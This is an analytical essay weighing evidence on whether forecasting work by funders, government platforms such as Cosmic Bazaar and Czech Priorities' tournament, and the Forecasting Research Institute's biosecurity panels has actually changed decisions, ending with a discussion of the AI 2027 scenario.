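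The grantmaker reports that the institutions in question are either eager for these habits of reasoning or think in ways that make the need for them obvious. This test is too easy to pass, since an enthusiastic think tank and a hostile one would both count in favour of the grant. Even a real need for forecasting would not show that forecasting will meet it, because a hostile institution may need it most and be least likely to listen.

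Founders Pledge also believes that too little time has passed to know whether this kind of work is useful, which is fair for a new grant. But if the think tank saved its draft recommendations before each exercise, and after two or three years the exercises had rarely changed them, Founders Pledge would have a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

### Did forecasts move money away from cultivated meat?

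Cultivated meat is grown from animal cells. If it became cheap, it could spare enormous numbers of animals, so animal welfare donors must decide how to divide their money between it and campaigns against the worst farming practices.

In the 2026 debate over forecasting grants, one participant argued that people are generally too optimistic about cultivated meat. Work by Linch Zhang, a researcher and forecaster, and by Open Philanthropy on how hard it is to produce had "plausibly" led donors to use millions of dollars better, the participant said, because there were good alternatives, such as campaigns to free hens from cages. The participant didn't name any donor or grant that changed as a result.

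Another participant, who works with The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, doubted that the forecasts had moved people in the right direction. If the forecasts were too pessimistic, donors may have moved money away from the better option. The Unjournal has been collecting more expert estimates on the question. The participant was also unsure whether a large crowd adds much here or whether everything depends on a few specialists.

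Donors can't decide where to give from an accurate forecast alone. If cultivated meat replaces most farmed meat by 2040, a welfare reform won in 2030 helps animals for about ten years, while if cultivated meat never does, the reform may help them for much longer. A pessimistic forecast is therefore a reason to fund reform campaigns, but it could also be a reason to spend more on cultivated meat, if the obstacle is a shortage of research that donors could pay for. To choose, a donor needs forecasts of whether cultivated meat will succeed with the extra money and without it.

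### Funders as users of forecasts

Newport thinks that organisations in the effective altruism movement, which champions forecasting, struggle to use it themselves. He says he has seen them ignore structured forecasting when making their own grants, and he asks how many of the people who enjoy reading forecasts change a decision because of them. He bases this on experience, not on a count of decisions. He also has an interest in the argument, since he complains that funders paid for platforms and research while people like him could not get money to train officials.

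GiveWell and Open Philanthropy both record predictions and buy forecasts, so the charge is too strong if taken literally. Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment for forecasts on H5N1 bird flu and Covid-19, and for a review of forecasts about AI systems that seek power. *Forecasting is Way Overrated* argues that if forecasting were useful, most of the money would go to forecasters working on important questions and little to platforms. These three purchases, which together cost only about $457,000, show that funders sometimes pay for answers they want, but not that any decision changed, which was Newport's question.

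Rosenberg says that FRI has completed commissioned research to directly inform grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, but he does not name the grants. He says FRI can't publish many details of its influence on decision-makers, and promises a fuller account later. Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation for the missing details when the work is with AI companies or national security officials. It is less convincing for Coefficient Giving, which publishes its grants and has its own reasons to show that the research was useful, since it pays for much of FRI's work. Coefficient Giving may still want to protect applicants it turned down.

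Coefficient Giving could follow GiveWell's example without naming any applicant. Before reading each commissioned forecast, its staff could record the chance that it would change a grant, and a year later the foundation could publish how many had done so. If ten forecasts with a 20% chance each had changed no grants, that would be weak evidence against buying more, since it would happen by luck about one time in nine. If thirty had changed none, the evidence would be much stronger, since that would happen by luck only about one time in 800.

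## Forecasting inside governments

A grant officer who reads a forecast can often act on it herself. In a ministry or an intelligence agency, the official who reads it usually has to persuade someone else, who may then have to persuade a minister. Anyone passing it along can reword the forecast or leave it out.

### How a forecast reaches a minister

Suppose a British ministry must decide by Friday whether to buy extra gas for the winter. The minister or a senior official asks the policy team for advice. The team writes a submission, a short paper that sets out the options and recommends one. Senior officials and the minister's private office (the civil servants who manage her papers) check it and may return it for changes. The minister reads the version they approve and decides. An outside forecaster must reach the policy team before it settles on a recommendation, because the people who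 see the paper later have little time to reopen the analysis.

The Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes the UK's national security assessments, and senior representatives from across government review and endorse them in the Joint Intelligence Committee. Ministers and senior officials then receive a text that the departments have agreed. The UK government expects its analysts to begin with the customer's needs and the decisions the customer has to make, according to its *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*. Forecasting platforms often write the question first and then look for a customer.

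The analysts also have to leave out the number. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) requires set terms instead of figures such as 55%, because most judgements do not come from quantitative data and a figure might look too precise. "Likely" covers roughly 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "unlikely" 25% to 35%. This rule hides moderate revisions but preserves most large ones. If a platform's forecast fell from 74% to 56%, the analyst would write "likely" both times, and a minister who would change her decision below 65% would not learn that the forecast had crossed her threshold. A fall from 80% to 30% would still reach her, as a change from "highly likely" to "unlikely".

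American agencies have had a similar scale since 2015, on which "likely" means 55% to 80%. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, a white paper funded by Open Philanthropy, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) argue that this range is too wide to be useful. They asked current and former officials what "moderately likely" meant to them. Most answers fell between 50% and 75%, and the average was about 56%.

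### The US intelligence agencies' prediction market

In 2010 IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. Employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could volunteer to use points to trade on world events. According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts.

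The market seems to have been fairly accurate. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on the market. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts who had not traded on those questions estimated the probabilities the words implied. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was significantly more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed this because the analysts had given their own forecasts on the same questions before interpreting the reports, which may have affected their reading. The translation may also have made the reports look less accurate, since an author who wrote "likely" might have given a different probability from the one the analysts inferred.

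Ciocca and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project beat the classified market by 25–30%, but their source is an interview with Tetlock, who co-led the project.

Analysts hardly used the market. One official told Samotin and colleagues that 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had cited it while it ran. That is about one citation for every 13,000 forecasts, and a citation is the weakest level of influence. None of the 25 people they interviewed knew of any attempt to include pooled forecasts from IARPA's public tournament in a finished report.

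The market closed because no office wanted to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments that draw on all the agencies, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that a permanent service was outside the agency's research mandate. The funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed national security professionals about the obstacles to using such platforms. They grouped the answers into five explanations, and one person could give several.

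| Explanation | Share of 25 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional incentive, and no office was responsible | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platform was hard to use | 8% |
| People could not see how it produced its numbers | 8% |

These opinions come from people the researchers found mostly through earlier work on forecasting. The percentages also come mainly from a question about how to make future platforms permanent, so they are an indirect measure of why this one failed. The individual answers are more informative. One official thought middle managers would fear a record of their errors, and another pointed out that the market gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's. One analyst had assumed the market was for bored colleagues "who did not have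 an actual job". A former user of intelligence reports found the forecasts interesting but not immediately relevant.

Another interviewee said that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true when the decision threshold lies outside that range, but the ministry buying gas might well have a threshold of 30%. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of which questions forecasters are asked. The Federation of American Scientists has published a similar criticism of IARPA's tournaments, whose organisers favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over questions that were relevant to policy.

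Many interviewees thought a senior champion could have saved the market, ideally someone who controlled a budget or who asked to see the crowd's forecast in the President's daily briefing. Sixty per cent of interviewees also favoured requiring analysts to mention relevant forecasts and explain any disagreement. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. A requirement would certainly produce more citations, but they would be even weaker evidence that analysts had used the forecasts. Explaining disagreements would be more valuable, because analysts would have to compare the forecast with their own reasoning before finishing the report.

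### Cosmic Bazaar

Britain began its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose team sets standards for intelligence analysts, ran it as a contest. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies gave probabilities on questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. They could use only public information, which made it easier to include people from many departments. The site ranked them by accuracy and offered no money.

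By April 2021, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on Cosmic Bazaar, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. About 200 took part regularly, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. Ciocca and colleagues give a total of 19,000 forecasts by November 2021. INFER (2023), the American platform that later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, counted 2,000 forecasters by February 2023.

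Cosmic Bazaar was clearly popular for a voluntary activity, but its accuracy is harder to judge because, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, the government did not publish the results. Ciocca and colleagues suggested the platform as a possible model for the United States, mainly because so many departments took part. The American market had more participants than Cosmic Bazaar, but analysts almost never cited it.

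The only public claims that Cosmic Bazaar affected policy are general and come from people involved. When INFER and Cosmic Bazaar began asking their forecasters the same questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, Adam Russell of INFER spoke of the "positive impact" both platforms had on policy and decision-making, but gave no example. The joint questions closed in January 2024, and neither partner has named an official who used the answers.

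James Newport of the Swift Centre writes that the UK has closed its internal forecasting market. He almost certainly means Cosmic Bazaar, but he gives no date or reason. The government was still interested in the method in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) asked to hear from companies that could supply and manage a crowd-forecasting platform. It wanted numerical forecasts on "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". This was an early inquiry to suppliers, with no contract attached, and the Cabinet Office did not say whether the new software would replace Cosmic Bazaar.

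Comparing the British and American platforms might have shown whether it matters who hosts them. Officials who set standards for analysts ran Cosmic Bazaar, the British platform, while the American market ended up with a research agency. If the American interviewees were right about incentives, British analysts should have used their platform more than American analysts used theirs. Nobody outside the British government can check this without figures on how often British assessments drew on Cosmic Bazaar.

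### The Czech ministries

The fullest public account of forecasting for a civil service comes from the Czech Republic. Czech Priorities, a Prague think tank aligned with the effective altruism movement, ran a tournament with Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. It chose to work outside foreign policy and intelligence, partly to find other uses for forecasting and partly because it had more contacts among senior officials in other ministries. The tournament had 54 questions, almost all developed with 16 public institutions and ministry departments, according to the final write-up, *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)*. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the tournament.

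The partners included the Czech ministries of education, health, justice, labour, industry and regional development, the Slovak finance ministry, the main public agency that funds applied research, and a few bodies outside government, such as a charity that teaches IT to women. They asked about domestic administration, such as how many children would start school a year late, how many teachers the country would need, and what would happen to personal insolvencies.

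Each partner went through the same procedure.

1. Scoping. The organisers met the officials several times to find out what they needed and how they would use a forecast. They learned to discuss needs first and to explain the format of forecasting questions only afterwards.
2. Forecasting. They put two to four questions for each partner on the platform, where about 100 people on average discussed and forecast them for three weeks. Forecasters could also listen to specialists and question them in two online consultations.
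3. Implementation. The organisers sent a written report with the pooled forecasts and the main reasons behind them, then met the partner to plan what to do with it. Sometimes they drafted the e-mail that the official would send to colleagues.

The organisers produced 16 reports, and Czech Priorities says that "a handful" of partners had acted on them by the final write-up. If a handful means five, that is a little under a third of the partners. The estimate comes from the organisers, who had worked hard to get partners to act on the reports.

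Czech Priorities also described partners who did not act on the forecasts. Some officials had chosen a topic because it would be generally useful, or because a forecast might support an argument they were already making, and they usually had too little reason to do anything with the answer. Czech Priorities concluded that a forecast should feed into analysis or strategy that is already under way. It also warned that partners who spend a long time developing questions, and then find that the answers don't help with any current work, may come to dislike forecasting, which would make them less likely to accept a useful forecast later.

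The procedure also had trouble keeping forecasters engaged. Weekly participation fell from about 160 people to about 40 over the six months. The median participant made 18 predictions, and so answered at most a third of the questions. The forecasts most likely to affect a decision concerned very specific indicators, and many people did not want to research obscure statistics. Those questions drew less discussion, which depended more on the few people who already knew the subject. The organisers responded by awarding a prize every three weeks for the most informative written reasons, which seemed to keep people engaged better than other rewards.

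### Three hundred thousand or five hundred thousand refugees

The project's best-known success came earlier and did not follow this procedure. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Czech Priorities' forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would come to the Czech Republic. The forecasters were probably members of a 60-person team that the think tank had recruited through an earlier tournament. The organisers turned the forecast into scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals, which they used in a study they wrote with PAQ Research on how to integrate the refugees.

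Czech Priorities says that several ministries then used the study to design support for housing, schooling and employment. Widely circulated estimates at the time were of tens of thousands of arrivals by the end of 2022, but more than 430,000 people arrived. A ministry that planned for 50,000 would have been about 380,000 places short, one that planned for 300,000 would have been about 130,000 short, and one that planned for 500,000 would have had about 70,000 too many.

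This is a better case than most, because the forecast differed greatly from what people expected and a pending decision depended on the number. But the account comes entirely from the think tank, which doesn't name the ministries or the measures they changed. Officials would also have noticed the number of arrivals themselves before long, so the forecast mainly gave them extra time, perhaps a few weeks, to look for flats and school places. Nobody has estimated the value of that time. The ministries may also have used the study for its advice on integration, which would have been much the same had the forecast matched expectations. The public evidence shows that officials consulted a study containing the forecast, but the claim that it changed a decision is plausible but unproven.

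Readers may also hear only about forecasts that turned out well. If only 50,000 refugees had come, the scenarios could have led the ministries to rent thousands of flats that stayed empty, and a think tank promoting forecasting would have had little reason to make the case its main example.

In 2021 the think tank also wrote a study of global trends, using forecasting tournaments as a supplementary method. The think tank says this study became a basis for the national strategy for funding research. Here too, officials received a finished analysis that already included the forecasts. It is harder to tell what the forecasts contributed, because the organisers used them only to reduce noise in the other judgements.

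### What RAND and the Swift Centre offer officials

INFER tried to serve American officials through a public website. The University of Maryland's intelligence and security laboratory ran it with the software company Cultivate Labs. INFER grew out of Foretell, a platform at Georgetown University, and began with questions on AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate. Ciocca and colleagues wrote that the laboratory would share the results with decision-makers to help them make the United States more competitive in science and technology. Ciocca and colleagues also expected two more platforms to follow later in 2022, one for the intelligence agencies.

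They also asked their interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years, and the average answer was 74%. That period has not ended, but the closure of RAND's initiative makes the answer look optimistic.

RAND also used the initiative to find and train forecasters. In a student contest run with Metaculus, participants forecast 21 questions on subjects such as North Korean nuclear tests and the risk of coups in Africa. RAND announced $3,800 in prizes for comments that identified what might drive the outcomes, and offered selected participants contact about career opportunities. Rewarding reasons makes sense because officials in the American interviews wanted to know why a forecast was high or low. But RAND described the questions as relevant to policy without naming an official who was waiting for the answers. INFER's public statements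 about influence are as general as Russell's.

The Swift Centre works more directly with officials. Newport says he has led workshops and small projects with teams in the Cabinet Office, the Treasury and the science and technology department. In a workshop, the people responsible for a policy can put their own probabilities on its risks and compare them. The Swift Centre's claims are also self-reported. Newport reports "record-breaking engagement" with a project on why officials do not adopt forecasting, but engagement measures participation or attention, and he names no decision that came out differently. Confidentiality may explain the lack of examples, as it may for FRI, but the claims still lack that evidence.

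### Do officials filter out the numbers?

Newport attributes the lack of influence partly to the clearance process. He says that if an official puts a raw percentage into a submission to a secretary of state, the private office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. If it does get through, the minister probably won't know what to do with it. At the Treasury, Newport worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. He adds that many political decisions do not depend on accurate predictions.

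The American interviews are weaker evidence for the opposite view than they seem. Most officials who talked to Ciocca and colleagues preferred percentages to words, and one wanted them rounded to the nearest five so as not to overstate their precision. But the white paper and Samotin and colleagues' article appear to draw on the same 25 interviews, since they share some quotations. When asked about making platforms last, more than half of these people gave answers that pointed to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. They may have liked percentages themselves while doubting that their superiors did. Nearly all of them had also agreed to talk about forecasting because they already knew about it.

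The Czech organisers report no case in which a superior struck a percentage out of a report. They had more trouble with specialists, some of whom refused to give probabilities while others argued that nobody could forecast such things. Respected experts' names on a report made little difference to the partner, who already trusted the organisers, but they mattered when the report went to other departments unfamiliar with forecasting. Newport describes a similar problem, in which the people who clear advice were not at the earlier meetings. However, Czech Priorities worked mainly with officials rather than ministers, so it may never have seen what happened to its numbers at higher levels.

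Even if Newport is right, a forecast can still have an effect after someone deletes it from the submission. Suppose the ministry's extra gas would cost £10 million and prevent a loss of £50 million if there is a shortage. Buying is worthwhile if the chance of a shortage is above 20%. The policy team assumes 10% and drafts a recommendation against buying, then reverses it after seeing a well-argued forecast of 35%. If the private office later cuts the 35% as too technical, the submission still recommends buying the gas. Forecasters should therefore worry more about the official who writes the first draft than about the minister's numeracy, and researchers who count percentages in ministers' papers will miss some of this influence.

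This applies less well when the minister disagrees with her officials. If she asks why they have changed their minds, "about a one in three chance" would be a better answer than "likely". The Czech scenarios also avoid the problem, since an official can plan housing for 300,000 people without knowing any probability theory. But readers may wrongly assume that two scenarios without probabilities are equally likely, or that the truth must lie between them.

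Newport's other main claim, that officials need help finding the question, has better support. Czech Priorities found fewer questions that forecasters could practically answer than it had expected, and needed several meetings to agree on them. It often used other methods instead, such as scenario planning or horizon scanning, which looks for early signs of change. Officials in the European Union already knew these methods, which also made it easier for the organisers to start a conversation. Czech Priorities concluded in its final write-up that finding officials willing to try new methods is usually not the main obstacle. This conflicts with Newport's picture of a resistant bureaucracy, although officials who agree to a free project are probably more open than most.

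### Why some forecasts were used

The table lists the strongest public claim of use in each case.

| Forecasts | How they reached officials | Use claimed | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prediction market | Classified website | 10 to 20 reports cited it | One official, in a scholarly study |
| Cosmic Bazaar | Internal website | General influence on policy | INFER, its partner |
| Czech tournament | Written reports and meetings | "A handful" of partners acted | The organisers |
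| Czech refugee forecast | Scenarios in a joint study | Several ministries designed support with the study | The organisers |
| INFER | Public website and shared results | General influence on policy | INFER |
| Swift Centre | Workshops and small projects | No specific decision | Its director |

A named client does not seem to be enough to get a forecast used. Every institution in the Czech tournament had helped write its own questions, yet most had apparently not acted by the time of the final write-up. No ministry seems to have commissioned the refugee forecast, but ministries already had to decide how much to prepare, which depended on the number of arrivals. This fits the organisers' observation that the partners who did nothing were interested in the subject but had no immediate use for the answer.

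Putting the forecast into an existing analysis probably helped too, but it matters who has to add it. An American analyst could have cited the prediction market in any report, but she would have had to find the relevant question, explain an unfamiliar method to her editors and defend the number if it turned out wrong, with little to gain. One interviewee said that even the format of the market's output made it awkward to cite in a finished estimate. In the Czech study, the people responsible for the forecast also helped write the analysis, so they didn't need to persuade anyone to include it.

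One war and a few unnamed partners are too little evidence to show how much each of these conditions contributes. The refugee crisis was also unusually urgent, and urgent decisions may draw more attention to any kind of evidence. Still, the conditions suggest a different service from the platforms governments have tried. A three-week public tournament, however accurate, will not help a policy team that needs an answer by Friday. Czech Priorities came to a similar view during its tournament. It planned to use short, attractive contests to find good forecasters and to keep a separate team of more than 30 of them ready to answer officials' questions quickly.

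## AI company safety rules, official reports and public debate

Several AI companies have published policies listing the precautions they will take once their models can do certain dangerous things. To write one, a company has to judge how much a new ability adds to a danger and how much of that increase a safeguard would remove. Both judgments are conditional forecasts, so these companies have a more obvious use for a forecasting panel than most ministries do. FRI has run such a panel on AI and biological risk, and its chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, says its work has informed company policies.

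### A panel on AI and epidemics

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. The workshop attendees may have been more worried than the average biologist.

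FRI asked experts and superforecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change under 13 assumptions about what large language models (LLMs) could do, and again with safeguards in place. The table gives some of the median expert's answers, and the superforecasters' were similar.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
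| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of solving problems in experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with two safeguards | 0.4% |

The first safeguard is for AI companies to protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's rules. The second is a law requiring firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

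Together the safeguards lower the risk in the influenza scenario by 0.85 percentage points, preventing at least 850 expected deaths a year. A government could compare that with the cost of screening. But if the scenario has only a one in ten chance of happening, the safeguards prevent about 85 expected deaths through it, plus any they prevent in milder scenarios. FRI says the package also includes a rule that the most advanced models stay proprietary, so that outsiders can't download them and remove the protection. Several developers publish powerful models for download, so the estimate may be too optimistic today.

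Most participants expected AI to match the best virologists on a virology test only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Like others, the panel had underestimated AI progress, but it had picked out a test that mattered. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers compared AI with virologists on this test because the experts had attached so much risk to it. The forecast apparently did change a decision, though it was the forecasting researchers' own decision about what to measure next.

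TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that recent developments could have made human-caused pandemics five times more likely than a year earlier. The reasoning is that experts had estimated a 1.5% risk if AI passed a certain test, and AI has now passed it, so the estimate must now be 1.5%. This doesn't follow automatically, because the experts were imagining AI passing the test years earlier than they expected, and they may have assumed that such AI would also be better at many other things. Once o3 had passed, they could also have concluded that the test was easier than they had thought.

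### A laboratory trial and a second survey

A later FRI survey gives some idea of what happened to the estimate. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in summer 2025 to see whether LLMs helped novices with laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs, some with biosecurity protections removed. Participants had eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus.

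In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists forecast the share of each group that would finish all three.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
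| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. A trial that small can't rule out that LLMs nearly double a novice's chances, but its result is hard to reconcile with the 15-point gain that the forecasters' medians implied. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, although the differences between the forecaster groups were not statistically significant.

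Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner with lab work. A company could therefore overstate the danger by relying only on test scores, or understate it by relying only on the trial, because the trial used models from mid-2025.

Before they learned the result, the 77 forecasters gave a median 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. That equals the first panel's baseline, even though AI had passed the virology test some months before. The new question was also slightly broader, covering outbreaks that cost $1 trillion as well as those that killed 100,000 people. If the first panel had correctly predicted how experts would react to AI passing the test, the figure should have been nearer 1.5%. Different people answered, and some may have expected new safeguards to cancel out the added risk. Even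 so, a company that had multiplied its own estimate by five in July 2025 would have found little support in the second survey.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They said their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. They did not expect this soon, forecasting 7% success with LLMs in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

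A company could use answers like these almost directly in a safety policy. It could promise stronger protections if a trial reached a stated success rate, and set that rate at the point where the added risk outweighs the cost of the protections. FRI's forecasts are better suited to that decision than most forecasts in the government cases were to the decisions in those cases.

### Did the companies use it?

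In a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Rosenberg wrote that FRI had informed decisions about AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, partly through "focused partnerships". He believed that this work had affected important decisions, though most of the details are confidential. James Newport's organisation, the Swift Centre, also says it has worked with leading AI companies to inform their decisions, but it doesn't name the companies or the decisions.

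The policies are little help in checking this. *Powerful Predictions*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, looked at how organisations working on AI use forecasts. Anthropic's policy included informal forecasts of how much a model's performance might improve between rounds of testing, and the company hoped to make these reliable enough for judging risk. The forecasts were apparently the company's own, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. OpenAI's framework mentioned forecasting only in passing, and Google DeepMind's did not seem to include it explicitly. The post does not mention FRI.

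Rosenberg does not point to any company policy or system card (the report a company publishes on a model's tests and risks) that cites FRI. He lists the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, among the efforts to track and respond to risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks. He says FRI has had "substantial engagement with the relevant actors", but he doesn't say that it shaped any provision of the code.

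Companies seldom credit the advisers who helped with an internal decision, so the missing citations prove little. Without them, though, outsiders have only his word. Marcus Abramovitch, who wrote the essay, offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and said that the private evidence might change his opinion. A similar arrangement would make sense for a funder. Coefficient Giving could ask someone with no stake in FRI to read the confidential material and report which level of influence it supports, without naming the companies.

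Judging FRI's influence also requires working out what the companies would have done anyway. One critic of FRI thought they would probably have behaved the same without it. The published explanation for the 2025 safeguards gives this view some support. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's summary of an international scientific review, says that major developers strengthened their safeguards after their own tests could not rule out that models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. TIME also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised similar concerns in the months before FRI's study appeared. The experts in the study had answered by the spring of 2025, so companies could have seen the results early, but their own tests would have given them enough reason to act.

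The direction of any influence is also uncertain. The first survey gave companies a reason to tighten their rules, and the second gave them a reason to relax them. Either change could be a mistake. Rosenberg has defended the work by arguing that superforecasters and specialists broadly agree about biological and cyber risks, its main subjects. But the two groups can agree and both be wrong, as they were on the laboratory trial, where they erred in the same direction.

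FRI's best defence is that a test alone doesn't set a policy. A test can show that a model answers virology questions as well as an expert, but someone still has to estimate how many more epidemics this will cause. Without outside forecasts, the company's own staff make that estimate, and their employer loses money if the answer delays a release. An independent panel could improve the estimate even if its own numbers are rough. Eli Lifland, who is sceptical of most forecasting grants, wrote in 2024 that forecasts to inform companies' risk policies seemed "like a great thing to try", though he was not certain they would work. He thought an earlier exercise, in which superforecasters reviewed a long report on the danger of power-seeking AI, had not been very useful.

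### Presentations to government agencies

Rosenberg says FRI has presented to, and continues to talk with, the US Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's science and technology department. He calls the potential to inform decisions there "highly important". The presentations show at most that officials consulted FRI, and his claim is about future influence.

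Rosenberg also says that senior American national security officials became interested in ForecastBench, FRI's comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, but he gives no public example of a decision they made with it.

### What a citation can show

Citations are easier to check. Rosenberg says that the International AI Safety Report, Stanford University's AI Index and some RAND reports cite FRI's research prominently, and that FRI has targets for increasing such citations. He argues that officials find it hard to cite ordinary forecasting platforms because their users are not the kind of experts governments usually consult.

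The Safety Report reviews scientific evidence for governments, and the AI Index compiles data every year. A forecast in either is one piece of evidence among hundreds, and neither shows whether it influenced policy. RAND's reports often recommend policies, so a reader can check whether a recommendation would still follow from the rest of the argument without the forecast.

A report might cite FRI's figures and recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA. Biosecurity specialists were recommending this long before chatbots could discuss virology, so the report could make the same recommendation without the figures. The recommendation would depend more on FRI if the report said that screening was worth its cost only when the yearly risk exceeded 1%, and then relied on the panel's estimate of 1.25%. Rosenberg identifies no recommendation of this kind.

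It is hard to tell from a citation whether research influenced a decision, as a reference to Epoch AI shows. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and places extra duties on the developer of such a model. The EU's questions and answers on these rules refer to Epoch's work, and *Powerful Predictions* suggests that Epoch's research may have informed the threshold.

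The estimates may have determined the threshold. Officials who wanted to cover only the few largest models could have seen estimates that 30 models had used more than 10²⁴ calculations and three had used more than 10²⁵, and so chosen the higher number. Or they could have already settled on 10²⁵ in negotiations and looked for a respectable source afterwards to explain the rule to the public. The questions and answers would contain the same reference in either case, so only an earlier draft or a participant's account could show which happened.

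Epoch's evidence also differs from a tournament's, because it comes mainly from estimating how much computing power developers have used and extending the trends, rather than from pooling people's probabilities. *Powerful Predictions* found two more official documents that refer to Epoch's work, a British discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and the Dutch government's vision for generative AI. The blog's author, who used an AI system to help with the search, considered three references very limited. Governments may find a measured trend easier to use than a panel's opinion, because officials can check the data behind it.

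### Career decisions and the arrival of AI

Forecasts can also affect what thousands of people do without appearing in any official document. Rosenberg points out that 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, bases some of it on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. He also mentions widely cited surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which ask AI researchers how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg says that a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027 informs much of the company's work.

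These examples are good reasons to believe that forecasts matter to people, but they are weaker support for funding tournaments, because none of them is a tournament. The AI Impacts surveys come closest, since they collect many specialists' estimates, but their questions about catastrophe won't have answers for a long time. Amodei's prediction was one executive's view.

*Powerful Predictions* describes a clearer case of a changed decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked for years on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication because it had concluded that such AI would probably arrive before its research could succeed. This forecast was the institute's own judgment, and no outsider had scored it.

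A student choosing between a five-year doctorate and an immediate job in AI policy may prefer the job if she expects AI to transform research within four years. If she expects that around 2050, the median date from LEAP's experts, the doctorate looks better. Her choice may depend on whose forecasts she reads. Lifland expects powerful AI much sooner than LEAP's median expert does, but he advises people in general to avoid steps that would badly harm them if it came late. Rosenberg would like FRI to collect more forecasts from people who expect rapid change, so that later results can show which group forecast more accurately.

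### AI 2027

The most widely read forecast of recent years is probably *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. It describes how AI might take over the work of AI researchers and then much else. Kokotajlo and his co-authors spread it through podcasts, social media and a well-designed website, and it became the basis of popular YouTube videos. In the debate over the scenario, a forecaster who works part-time for the Swift Centre wrote that "(I think) the Vice President" had read it, but gave no source. Even if he did read it, that would not show that he decided anything differently.

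The year in the title, 2027, was Kokotajlo's median date when the authors began writing. By the time the draft was nearly finished, his median had moved to 2028, and rewriting the draft would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's median was later still. Lifland defends keeping 2027 because it was a plausible year and he thinks a scenario may fairly depict the most likely year, provided that its authors say so. A reader who took the title as the authors' central estimate would still have been misled by at least a year.

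A pseudonymous critic, titotal, later found mistakes in the statistical model behind the dates, and Kokotajlo and Lifland paid him $500 for finding them. They agreed that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not show a typical run of the model, and they removed one of their arguments that progress would accelerate. They kept their main conclusion, that AI might well write software better than the best people by the end of 2027. Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available.

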